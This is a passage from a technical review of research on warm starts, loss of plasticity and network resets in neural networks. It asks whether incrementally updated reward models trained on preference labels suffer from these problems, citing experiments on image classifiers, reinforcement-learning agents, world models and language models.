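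At the start of the second stage, unseen images produced much larger gradients than images the network had already fitted. Ash and Adams attribute the gap to this imbalance, which they argue makes the network learn differently from one trained on all the data at once. Shrinking all the weights and adding a little noise before each round evened out the gradients and closed the gap.

The Bradley-Terry loss creates the same imbalance, since its slope is close to zero on labels the reward model already fits but 0.5 on a new pair the model considers a toss-up. New labels therefore dominate the first updates after a warm start. Because the old labels have little effect on those updates, any harm from the old weights must come from the features they have already formed. Evening out the gradients may not be enough to fix this. Ash and Adams note that heavy noise evens them out, but it damages what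 the network has learned and doesn't fully close the gap.

### Memorised noise and decayed learning rates

Memorised noise is another possible cause. When training examples are few, a network can fit them using accidental details instead of the features that determine their labels. The loss on these examples is then close to zero, so they contribute little to learning more general features when new data arrives. This would explain why warm starts do harm even when all the data comes from one source, and why the harm is greater when the first portion of data is small. It does not as easily explain harm after only a few epochs, when the network has not yet fitted its first examples.

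More recent work attributes much of the loss of plasticity to the learning rate. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) note that a step of a given size changes a network less when its weights are large. For networks whose output stays the same when all the weights double, they define the effective learning rate as η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent and about η/‖θ‖ for optimisers such as Adam. If the weights triple in size, the effective rate falls to a ninth of its former value with plain gradient descent, or about a third with Adam, even though the developer has not changed η.

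Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 10, 50 or 100 per cent of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on all of it for another 70. When they held the size of the weights fixed and raised the learning rate again for the second stage, final accuracy no longer depended on how much data the network had started with. Raising the learning rate alone worked less well. The updates were about as large, but they changed the internal features less. They conclude that a warm-started network generalises poorly when its features stop changing, and that a high enough effective learning rate makes the features change again.

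Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, got a similar result from the learning rate alone. Pawlak trained a ResNet first on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images (2 per cent of the training set) and then on the full set for 160 epochs, while the learning rate fell by 3 per cent per epoch. Longer training on the small subset did more harm, but the harm disappeared when Pawlak reset the rate to its initial value as the rest of the data arrived. Restarting at a rate below the decayed one increased the harm.

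Learning-rate decay can't fully explain the gap, because Ash and Adams held the rate constant in their main experiments. But they held it at 0.001, the lowest value in the usual schedule for such networks, so their warm-started ResNets never had a high rate to help them escape their first solution. They also reported a gap in a further test with a standard learning-rate schedule and batches of 10,000 images, which is harder to reconcile with Pawlak's results. Pawlak's use of weight decay, which limits how large the weights grow, may explain the difference, but neither experiment tested this.

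None of these networks was a reward model. A small reward model in a control task trains from random weights over many rounds, so its weights have time to grow. The mechanism is probably weaker in a language model that is fine-tuned only briefly. Wolf and colleagues, for instance, train their reward models for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, so the weights cannot grow much.

### When warm starts do no harm

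*Revisiting Warm-Start Training* reports that warm starts generalised as well as fresh ones when training included standard techniques such as data augmentation, which slightly alters each example every time the network sees it (for instance, by cropping or flipping an image). This held for networks trained from scratch, fine-tuned pretrained models and foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. The paper argues that earlier studies often left out these standard techniques.

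Ash and Adams used no augmentation, so the two sets of results are compatible. Augmentation makes accidental details harder to memorise, which also fits the memorised-noise account. But reward models have no obvious equivalent. Swapping answers A and B and reversing the label leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so it adds nothing. Cutting labelled clips into shorter ones, as Hu and colleagues did in control tasks, is closer. For language-model reward models, the fine-tuning finding is more relevant than the augmentation finding, because these models also start from a pretrained checkpoint.

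Ash and Adams's experiments suggest that the value of a warm start depends on how much new data there is. They trained a ResNet on one image dataset and then on varying fractions of another. The earlier training often helped when the second dataset was small, but past some amount of data, starting from random weights frequently did better. A reward model usually has few labels compared with the text used in pretraining, which is a reason to keep the pretrained weights. The experiments don't show whether to keep last round's preference training as well.

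### Language models and preference labels

In *LLM2LLM*, Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024) found a clear difference between restarting from the base model each round and continuing from the previous round's weights. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on 100 examples. In each of ten rounds, a stronger model wrote one new example for every original example that the fine-tuned model got wrong, and the new examples joined the training set. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, restarting gave 23.75 per cent accuracy and continuing gave 14.71 per cent. On CaseHOLD, a set of questions about legal rulings, the figures were 64.50 and 60.50 per cent.

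Over the ten rounds, continued fine-tuning produced fewer new examples than fresh starts did, with 230 versus 471 for GSM8K and 154 versus 198 for CaseHOLD. Some of the difference in accuracy may come from having fewer examples.

With one new example per mistake, 230 examples imply that the continued models got about 23 per cent of the original GSM8K problems wrong, averaged over the rounds, while the restarted models got about 47 per cent wrong. The continued models fitted their earliest data better but did worse on the test. This suggests that they overfitted the small original set, as Lee and colleagues propose, rather than losing the ability to fit data in general. The result may not apply to reward models, which learn to score pairs and typically receive thousands of labels, whereas these models learned to produce answers from fixed solutions.

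Evidence from text classifiers is thin. Ash and Adams found a clear warm-start gap in a small recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, trained on batches of 1,000 reviews, but it had no pretraining comparable to a modern reward model's. In active learning, where the model helps choose which examples people label, researchers often start afresh as a precaution. For example, *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) restarted from pretrained BERT after every 100 labels, citing Ash and Adams, but did not test continuing from the previous weights.

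*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) also reinitialised its model after each new batch of preference labels, so that differences in performance would reflect how the labels were chosen. It trained models of about 800 million parameters with direct preference optimisation, in which the policy's own probabilities serve as an implicit reward model. Its preliminary results from carrying the weights over were promising, which is limited evidence for warm starts on preference data.

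Studies with separate reward models have mostly kept the reward model's starting weights fixed. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the second round's reward model started from a pretrained agent's weights and trained on old and new labels together. Wolf and colleagues vary how they combine the labels, how they combine the reward models and where the policy starts, but every reward model begins from the same checkpoint with a new head. Asghari and colleagues' periodic and online schedules differ in their starting weights, but also in which labels each update uses and how often the policy changes, so any of these could explain a difference in results.

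## How neural networks lose the ability to learn

The warm-started image classifiers described above could still fit new training data, which a network that has lost plasticity struggles to do. Researchers reported loss of plasticity in small networks more than two decades ago, and Dohare and colleagues described it more fully in *Nature* in 2024, using long sequences of tasks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) recount in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* that in Dohare and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the loss tended to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks.

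Researchers still disagree about why neural networks lose plasticity. The main proposed causes are inactive units, less varied features, large weights and a badly shaped loss surface. None of the measurements below come from reward models, so each cause applies to reward models only if they meet the conditions that produce it.

### Testing whether a network can still learn

The most direct test is to give the network something new to learn. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, copy the network's current weights θₜ, train the copy on a randomly generated target for a fixed number of steps, and record the final loss. Plasticity is then

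P(θₜ) = b − E[ℓ(θₜ*)]

where θₜ* are the copy's weights after this training, ℓ is the loss, E is the average over many random targets, and b is the loss of a simple baseline such as always predicting the mean. The change since the start of training is P(θₜ) − P(θ₀), which is negative if the network has become worse at learning. For a reward model, θ₀ would be its fresh-start weights, and the new targets could be preference labels that it has never seen.

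In these experiments, networks from later in training learned more slowly, but their loss did not level off at a higher value. The result therefore depends on how many steps the test runs. By contrast, in the earlier example of 400 old labels against 100 new ones, the loss stalls no matter how long training runs.

### How a reward model differs from a value network

Much of this research concerns agents' value networks, which are trained toward the target r + γf(θ′, s′, a′). Here r is the reward just received, γ is a discount factor, and f(θ′, s′, a′) is the estimate of later reward from a slightly older copy of the same network, so the target changes as the network's weights change. Lyle and colleagues built simple games in which the agent's actions had no effect on which image came next, and the networks still lost plasticity. Most of the change in the networks' training came from these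 moving targets, which a reward model doesn't have.

Training on large targets can reduce a network's ability to learn, even when the targets stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step, with discount factor γ = 0.99, has a true value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), networks trained on random numbers plus a large constant became worse at learning new numbers, and larger constants did more damage. The paper attributes a significant share of earlier examples of plasticity loss in deep reinforcement learning to target size alone. The Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on the average score, so a reward model trained with it has no such large targets to fit.

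Sudden changes also do more harm than gradual ones. In the same paper's experiments, image classifiers were trained on random labels, some of which were replaced at intervals, with the same total number of replacements in each run. Replacing 1 per cent of the labels at a time did little harm, replacing 10 per cent did much more, and replacing all of them at once did the most. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) likewise finds that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually.

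When a reward model continues training on all its labels, its training data changes fairly gradually because the old labels stay in the dataset. An incremental update with large rounds replaces the whole training set at once. Even then, the new labels mostly follow the same standards as the old ones, whereas the random labels in these experiments were unrelated to the previous ones.

| | Value network | Small reward model for control | Reward model for text |
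|---|---|---|---|
| Training target | Reward plus the network's own estimate | A judge's choice | A judge's choice |
| What changes | Inputs and targets | Inputs | Inputs |
| Average output | Set by the targets | Not set by the loss | Not set by the loss |
| Starting weights | Usually random | Random | Pretrained |
| Normalisation and residual paths | In newer designs | Usually neither | Both |

(A residual path carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output.)

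*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the three parts of agents that learn from images: the encoder, which processes the image; the actor, which chooses actions; and the critic, which is the value network. It concluded that plasticity loss in the critic was the main obstacle to training. The actor's inputs change as the policy changes, much as a reward model's do, but the actor also trains on the critic's changing estimates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing inputs.

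### Dormant units

A unit in a neural network can become so inactive that it contributes almost nothing. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the usual measure. For unit i in a layer of H units,

sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / [(1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ(x)|]

where hᵢ(x) is the unit's output for input x and E is the average over inputs. The unit is τ-dormant if sᵢ ≤ τ. With τ = 0.01, a unit whose average output is 0.004 in a layer that averages 0.8 has a score of 0.005 and counts as dormant. In agents playing Atari games, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training.

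The most common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, the unit receives no gradient and ordinary training can't reactivate it. In 2024, experiments by Lyle and colleagues showed how a sudden change of labels can deactivate units this way. The network first has to undo its confident predictions. Meanwhile, updates to a unit's weights tend to raise or lower its input for all examples together. Many units shut down, and only some recover as the network learns the new labels.

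The Adam optimiser can make loss of plasticity worse. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, and with default settings the first average adjusts about 100 times faster. If gradients jump from near zero to a steady higher level, Adam's steps peak at about 6.6 times their normal size about 11 steps later. In 2023 experiments by Lyle and colleagues, such a jump shut down most of a network's ReLU units, but changing two of Adam's settings prevented this. A reward model's gradients can jump like this when new labels arrive, because the labels it already fits give almost no gradient. The jump is smaller when each batch contains mostly old labels.

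PEBBLE's reward model is a typical small network for control tasks. Its hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of negative inputs and so never die completely. Its output goes through the tanh function, which keeps each time step's score between −1 and 1 and can saturate. The slope of tanh at a score of r is 1 − r². At a score of 0.99 the slope is about 0.02, so a label that contradicts this score produces only about a fiftieth of the gradient it would at a score of zero. But such a model can fit its labels without extreme scores. If one 50-step clip scores an average of 0.1 more per step than another, its total score is 5 higher, and the model gives a 99.3 per cent probability that the judge will choose it.

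Counts of dormant units can understate or overstate the damage to a network. They miss ReLU units whose input is positive for every example, which pass that input through unchanged and add no expressive power. They can also make a working network look damaged. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) describes agents that reached expert play in Pong with only 3 to 8 live units out of 64, although training took far longer than usual. Subtracting the average screen from every image raised the number of live units from 3–6 to 59–63, and the agents learned much faster. In Breakout, the same step also kept more units alive, but scores didn't clearly improve.

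Norton attributes dead units to layer inputs that lie far from zero relative to how much they vary. The ratio of that distance to the variation was about 27.5 for randomly encoded Pong screens and 0.9 for activations inside GPT-2, an early language model. On that evidence, a small network trained on top of a frozen language model should be much less prone to dead units than Norton's Pong agents were.

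Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* that activation scores are less reliable in newer architectures. In a network with residual paths, the activation measured after two branches merge doesn't isolate what a unit in either branch contributed. Normalisation rescales a whole layer, which hides unusually weak units. With activation functions other than ReLU, an output near zero may still be informative. In a simulated dog task, resets guided by activation scores missed units that had stopped learning and erased many that were still learning well.

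Liu and colleagues replace the activation in the formula with the size of the loss gradient at each unit. This suits transformers better, but in a reward model the score would depend mainly on the few labels that the model still gets wrong.

### Falling feature rank

If the hundreds of units in a network's last hidden layer all vary together, the layer supplies only a few distinct features. To measure this, researchers put the features for many inputs into a matrix and compute its singular values, which give the amount of variation in each independent direction. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) count the singular values above a threshold. When they enlarged their agents' networks from 4.5 million to 109 million parameters, the critic's count fell markedly and performance deteriorated, although these networks had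 both normalisation and residual paths.

Feature rank measured with a fixed threshold depends on the size of the features as well as their variety. Singular values of 10, 1 and 0.05 give a rank of 2 at a threshold of 0.1, but tripling every feature raises the rank to 3 without adding any information. A low rank may also be all that the task needs. In the 2023 experiments by Lyle and colleagues, higher feature rank was associated with greater plasticity in some tasks and lower plasticity in others, depending on how the game gave out rewards.

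The way reward models are trained particularly favors low rank. With the linear head described earlier, whose score is r = θ·φ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is (p − y)θ for answer A and the negative of that for answer B. At any moment, every label therefore pushes the last layer's features along the same line, whereas a classifier with ten classes has ten such weight vectors. A small control network has to build all its features from this narrow signal. A language model already has features learned from predicting tens of thousands of possible tokens, and a short round of fine-tuning may leave most of them in place. No study cited here measures how much rank a reward model loses over several rounds.

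### Growing weights

Growing weights lower the effective learning rate of a network with normalisation layers, defined here as η/‖θ‖, the convention for Adam. In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) warn that this rate can approach zero too soon for the problem the network is learning.

A rough calculation shows how much weight growth could affect reward models. In a network with normalisation, each step is at roughly a right angle to the weights, so the square of each step's size adds to the square of the weights' size. If a language model's weights have a typical size of 0.02 and each step changes them by 0.00001, their typical size after 100,000 steps is √(0.0004 + 0.00001), an increase of about 1 per cent. A small network with weights of 0.04 and steps of 0.0003 would reach 0.05 after 10,000 steps, which lowers the effective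 learning rate by a fifth.

However, small reward models often lack normalisation, so the formula is only a loose guide for them. Their weights can also do harm when labels are unanimous, because training then keeps enlarging the weights and pushes a tanh output towards its limits.

Weight size is also a poor warning sign. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that the average weight in a 106-million-parameter language model shrank for 12 training cycles after the model's ability to learn had begun to decline. In a model half that size, the average weight rose steadily while the ability to learn improved.

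### Poor curvature

Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes along each direction in the space of weights. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Very high curvature makes large steps unstable, while very low curvature makes progress slow.

Ordinary training can change the curvature of the loss in ways that hinder later learning. Lyle and colleagues compared a network trained by gradient descent on changing data with a copy that took random steps of the same size. The largest eigenvalues of the loss Hessian grew much faster in the trained network, and its gradients for different inputs began to conflict.

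*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) focuses on directions that become too flat. In a simplified network, the error in each direction shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue, just as the influence of the starting weights did in the earlier example. For the error to fall to a fraction γ of its initial size within K steps, the eigenvalue must be at least about −ln γ/(ηK), which is 0.069 when η = 0.1, K = 1,000 and γ = 0.001. The ε-rank is the number of eigenvalues above this threshold.

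Prakash and colleagues trained a network on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two classes of photograph. At task 100, the Hessian had a broad range of usable eigenvalues, but by task 1,400 nearly all of them had collapsed towards zero. The network was more accurate on tasks when it started them with a higher ε-rank.

A reward model can appear to have this fault when nothing is wrong. The curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is low on old labels that the model fits well. Measuring curvature only on the newest labels avoids most of this problem, but curvature is also low on pairs that the model confidently ranks the wrong way, even though those pairs produce a strong gradient.

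*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) traces part of the slowdown to individual weight matrices. During training, a matrix comes to amplify some directions far more than others, and gradients along the weak directions barely reach the earlier layers. The harm depends on whether fitting new data requires those directions. If a reward model learned to detect off-topic answers in round 1 and must check dates in round 2, the features for dates might lie in directions that round 1 left weak. In the paper's analysis of a two-layer linear network, the minimum time to learn a new task grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the strongest and weakest directions. Raising that ratio from 10 to 1,000 would roughly triple the minimum time.

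### One fault or several

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents and found that weight size, feature rank and the number of inactive units could each correlate with either more or less plasticity, depending on the task. They took this as evidence against any of these being a general cause of plasticity loss. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) similarly found that no earlier explanation held in every setting it examined.

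Lyle and colleagues (2024) explain how a cause of plasticity loss can still be a poor predictor of it. For example, growing weights can harm a network, but if all its units saturate, it receives no gradients, so its weights stop growing even though it can no longer learn. The researchers argue that several independent mechanisms reduce plasticity, and that blocking one does not stop the others. In their classification experiments, combining layer normalisation with a penalty on large weights worked better than treatments aimed at a single mechanism.

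Prakash and colleagues prefer a single explanation, because treatments designed for different faults all prevented spectral collapse in their experiments. This may be compatible with there being several causes, since Lyle and colleagues also found that networks damaged in different ways ended up with similar gradient patterns. Separate causes may therefore lead to a common final state. A test of how well a reward model learns from new labels is therefore more trustworthy than any single internal measurement.

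### When the fault is something else

Reinforcement learning agents often fail when they make many updates per new data point, and resetting their networks often fixes this. Researchers have commonly attributed these failures to primacy bias or loss of plasticity, but *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) attributes them to unstable training caused by wrong value estimates. These estimates can be wrong because a value network has to evaluate the actions the current policy would take in situations that earlier policies reached, and the stored data may contain no examples of those actions.

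They tested this on a simulated dog learning to walk. They set aside 5 per cent of the agent's experience, returned the simulator to those situations and took the actions the current policy would choose. The value network's error was larger on the set-aside data than on its training data, and larger still on the current policy's actions. The network overestimated values more as the replay ratio increased.

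Voelcker and colleagues then replaced 5 per cent of each training batch with simulated experience of the current policy's actions. Training became stable at high replay ratios, and resets barely improved the results. When they simulated random actions instead, most of the benefit disappeared, so the extra data alone can't explain the improvement. They found no strong evidence of primacy bias or plasticity loss in these control tasks.

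They suggest that plasticity loss may be more common in Atari games or when an agent can't keep all its data. The design of their networks may also have prevented the problem they were looking for. The networks limited the size of features and treated value prediction as classification, and classification reduced plasticity loss in experiments by Lyle and colleagues.

Their explanation partly applies to reward models. A reward model's mistakes don't feed back into its own training targets, so the runaway overestimation shouldn't occur. But a reward model must also score behaviour that its labels don't cover. New labels on current behaviour could fix that without changing the network's ability to learn. If a reset improved a reward model, that alone wouldn't prove that the model had lost plasticity.

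### Pretrained language models

The most direct evidence on language models comes from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, who trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers). Each model trained on eight languages in turn, five billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on five billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

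All the models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined from the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters kept improving until the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5 per cent at first. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language weren't necessary for the decline. The researchers restarted the optimiser for each language, so outdated running averages can't explain the result.

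They estimate that the decline begins after T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269 blocks of five billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. That is 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters. For a model with nine billion, the size of Asghari and colleagues' reward model, it is about 11 trillion, but this extrapolates the formula to a model nearly 30 times larger than any it was based on.

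Preference training involves far less text. If each of the 200,000 comparisons in Asghari and colleagues' pipeline contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 200 million, or 4 per cent of a single block. The volume of text in reward-model updates is therefore unlikely to cause this kind of decline, though training on a narrow preference loss might do damage faster than training on ordinary text. If long pretraining has already caused the decline, it affects fresh and warm starts alike, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them.

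Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found signs of such damage in a model with one billion parameters. After training to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count this as plasticity loss, but Springer and colleagues' explanation is closer to forgetting. They find that longer pretraining makes a model's abilities more sensitive to any change in its weights, so fine-tuning does more damage. A reward model with that weakness might fit each new round of labels well but lose some of its general knowledge of text every time. Returning to the pretrained checkpoint instead of using a warm start would undo the accumulated damage.

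Choices made during pretraining also affect how well a model adapts. Han, Bordt and colleagues found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) that stronger weight decay during pretraining led to larger gains from fine-tuning. Some models that performed worse than others after pretraining performed better than them after fine-tuning, so the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss isn't necessarily the best starting point for a reward model.

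Restoring a language model's plasticity doesn't work if it discards too much of what the model has learned. *FIRE* (2026) tested ways of continuing language model pretraining on new data. Models restarted from random weights could not outperform models that kept their old weights, even when the old weights had already lost plasticity. Restarting a text reward model avoids this problem because it keeps the pretrained weights.

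## Experiments on primacy bias in agents and world models

Most evidence that early training can harm later learning comes from agents trained on a growing store of their own experience. None of the networks in this section is a reward model, but some resemble one more closely than others.

### Bad data or bad weights

Nikishin and colleagues first tested an extreme case, training Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard agent for control tasks, to make a simulated quadruped run. The agent collected 100 data points and made 100,000 updates on those alone, then went back to the usual one update per step. It had still not recovered after almost a million steps of new experience. An L2 penalty on the weights didn't help at any of the eleven strengths tested, from 0.00001 to 1.

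This heavy-priming test shows that early training can do lasting damage, but it doesn't show whether the damage is in the network or in the data. An agent gathers its own data, so if priming leaves it with a poor policy, it will collect poor experience, and even an undamaged network might fail to learn from that.

On the same task, a SAC agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. To test whether its data or its weights were at fault, Nikishin and colleagues started a new agent with the same settings, random weights and the failing agent's stored experience. Over ten runs, the new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The stored data were therefore good enough to learn from, and the fault lay in the failing agent's weights.

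A study of reward models should use this swap rather than the priming test. Priming used each data point at least 1,000 times before any new data arrived, whereas Wolf and colleagues' reward models go through their labels five times, so a failure under priming wouldn't show whether an ordinary schedule causes one. The swap looks for the cause of a failure that arose in normal training. The experimenter takes a reward model that misranks the policy's newest outputs, trains a fresh model on exactly the same labels, and tests both on held-out comparisons of new outputs. If the fresh model ranks them better, the inherited weights caused the failure. If both do equally badly, a reset won't help, and the labels are more likely the problem.

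Swapping in a fresh model would be a cleaner test with a reward model than it was with an agent. The new SAC agent kept collecting its own experience, so its data soon differed from the failing agent's. A reward model doesn't gather its own labels, so the experimenter can keep them the same for both models. Even then, better rankings from the fresh model would show a warm-start gap, but not necessarily a loss of plasticity.

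### What resets achieved

If the problem lies in the weights and not the data, the obvious remedy is to reinitialise some or all of the weights periodically and keep the data. Nikishin and colleagues tried this on SAC, DrQ (which learns control tasks from images) and SPR (which plays Atari games). The table gives interquartile means with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Control scores run from 0 to 1,000. On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

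| Agent and tasks | Weights reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| SAC, 10 control tasks | All, every 200,000 steps | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ, 19 control tasks | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

Each figure comes from the best settings found for that version of the agent, so the comparison is fair to the agents that kept their weights. The two intervals for SAC overlap slightly. SPR's ordinary mean rose from 0.58 to 0.91, far more than its interquartile mean did, but a single game, Up N Down, accounts for over half of that rise. In Pong, resets turned a narrow average win into a clear loss.

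Scores dropped after each reset and then recovered quickly, because the agent could relearn from its stored experience. When Nikishin and colleagues also deleted DrQ's stored experience at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. A reward model's preference labels correspond to this stored experience, so the result is evidence against resetting a reward model and retraining it on only the newest labels, at least for a small network without pretraining.

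Two smaller experiments rule out some simple explanations. Resetting only the optimiser's running averages changed almost nothing. Returning the reset layers to their initial random weights worked about as well as drawing new ones, so the agents had not merely begun with unlucky weights.

### The role of the replay ratio

The benefit of a reset depends heavily on the replay ratio, the number of gradient updates per new data point. These are SAC's interquartile means on the ten control tasks:

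| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 (389–609) | 401 (308–497) |
| 9 | 459 (341–576) | 628 (514–730) |
| 32 | 301 (193–430) | 651 (542–750) |
| 128 | 149 (86–242) | 584 (487–679) |
| 256 | 39 (18–79) | 520 (418–619) |

At SAC's default of one update per step, resets probably hurt performance. With more updates per step, the agent without resets got steadily worse, while the agent with resets improved up to 32 updates per step. Resets did more than undo the harm of overtraining, since the best score with them (651) is well above the best without them (500).

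Other groups have found a similar pattern. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues used resets to train agents with about ten times the usual number of updates. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) reports that an ordinary agent got worse as the replay ratio rose. In its experiments, resets helped most at high ratios, but performance often collapsed just after a reset.

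Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested more than 60 versions of SAC on 14 tasks from two benchmarks. At a high replay ratio, periodic resets were the most robust treatment across both benchmarks. But resets also changed measures of overestimation and overfitting, often by more than treatments designed for those problems did. A successful reset is therefore weak evidence about which problem the agent had.

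### The case against early overfitting

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, doubt that the primed agents had overfitted. They repeated the priming test on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. Their agents collected 1,000 samples and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. More priming caused a longer delay in learning, but the agents could recover given enough time and data.

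During priming, the agents' value estimates became absurdly high, even for the stored data. An overfitted network should get those values right because it has memorised them. Like Voelcker and colleagues, Hussing and colleagues attribute this to overestimated values for actions missing from the data, and they think the optimiser's momentum makes the errors grow. When they rescaled the critic's last-layer features to unit length, the values stayed reasonable and primed agents began learning at once. In ordinary training on control tasks, the rescaled agent with 8 updates per step and no resets scored about the same on average as a standard agent with resets and 32 updates per step.

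They acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because resets still improved the rescaled agent at 32 updates per step. But better network designs seem to remove much of the problem. With the architecture in *SimBa* (2024), SAC kept improving without resets as the replay ratio rose from 2 to 16, and adding resets improved it further.

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) found evidence for both accounts. They trained SAC on three control tasks with random noise added to the agent's observations, and repeatedly tested how well the critic could fit small random changes to its own outputs. In the two harder tasks, plasticity fell most sharply very early in training. Resets helped more on those tasks as the noise increased. In the worst case, a quadruped with very noisy observations, runaway value estimates did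 more damage than gradual loss of plasticity.

This dispute matters for reward models because runaway values shouldn't occur in them, so any share of SAC's failure that runaway values cause does not carry over. The SAC scores above are not enough to determine how large that share is.

One demonstration avoids the problem by training on fixed targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) describes a network trained to predict the returns actually earned by a series of policies, which were saved while an agent was learning Up N Down. The network took longer to reduce its training error on each successive policy's data, unless the researchers reinitialised its weights. An incrementally updated reward model faces a similar sequence of datasets. But the targets in this experiment grew as the policies improved, which may explain some of the slowdown, and a reward model's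 targets don't grow this way.

### Resetting the world model instead of the agent

A world model is a network that learns to predict what will happen when an agent acts. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent's policy trains on experience that the world model simulates, including its mistakes. This makes a world model more similar to a reward model than a value network is. The world model also learns by ordinary supervised training on a dataset that grows as the policy changes. Its targets are records of what happened, so they stay fixed when its weights change.

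In *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, Qiao, Lyu and Li studied MBPO, a method that trains a SAC agent on experience simulated by an ensemble of seven world models. In their first task, which used a one-legged robot called Hopper, resetting the agent greatly improved plain SAC but made MBPO worse when both used 32 agent updates per step. MBPO's agent performed better as the number of updates rose to 40 per step, and its performance declined only at 80.

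The world model was much more sensitive to frequent updates than the agent was. By default, MBPO updates the world model once every 250 steps. Doubling that rate made little difference, but multiplying it by five or ten markedly reduced the agent's score. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the agent is less vulnerable because it trains on plenty of varied, slightly noisy simulated experience, while the world model learns only from the real data.

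They therefore reset the last two of the four hidden layers in each world model every 20,000 steps, without resetting the agent. The table shows average returns over five runs, first without and then with these resets.

| World-model update rate | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10,893 → 10,024 | 3,455 → 3,588 | 3,812 → 3,612 | 4,012 → 3,123 |
| 2 × default | 11,093 → 10,937 | 3,345 → 3,643 | 4,133 → 3,910 | 4,452 → 3,904 |
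| 5 × default | 11,783 → 11,393 | 2,374 → 3,781 | 3,997 → 4,128 | 3,546 → 4,321 |
| 10 × default | 11,847 → 11,748 | 2,631 → 3,123 | 2,398 → 3,266 | 3,135 → 4,104 |

At five and ten times the default rate, resets raised the scores on every task except HalfCheetah, which does not seem to suffer from the problem. Some of these gains are uncertain. For Walker2d at ten times the default, the 95 per cent intervals overlap, running from 943 to 3,782 without resets and from 2,411 to 4,053 with them. The Humanoid intervals at that rate are far apart.

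On three of the four tasks in the table, however, the highest score came from a world model that was never reset. For Humanoid, that score was 4,452, at twice the default rate. This suggests that for MBPO, resets mostly repaired damage that a developer could have avoided by training the world model less often. If reward models behave similarly, making fewer passes over the labels might help as much as a reset.

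DreamerV2, an agent that trains entirely inside its world model, gave a similar result on 20 control tasks. Qiao and colleagues moved the weights of its transition predictor 80 per cent of the way to new random values every 200,000 steps. At the default rate of one world-model update per five steps, these resets lowered the interquartile mean score from 687 to 633. They raised it from 617 to 700 at five times the default rate, and from 534 to 673 at ten times. The main comparison uses the best rate for each version and gives 762 without resets and 783 with them. The intervals for these two scores overlap almost entirely, and both scores are hard to reconcile with the scores by rate, none of which is above 700.

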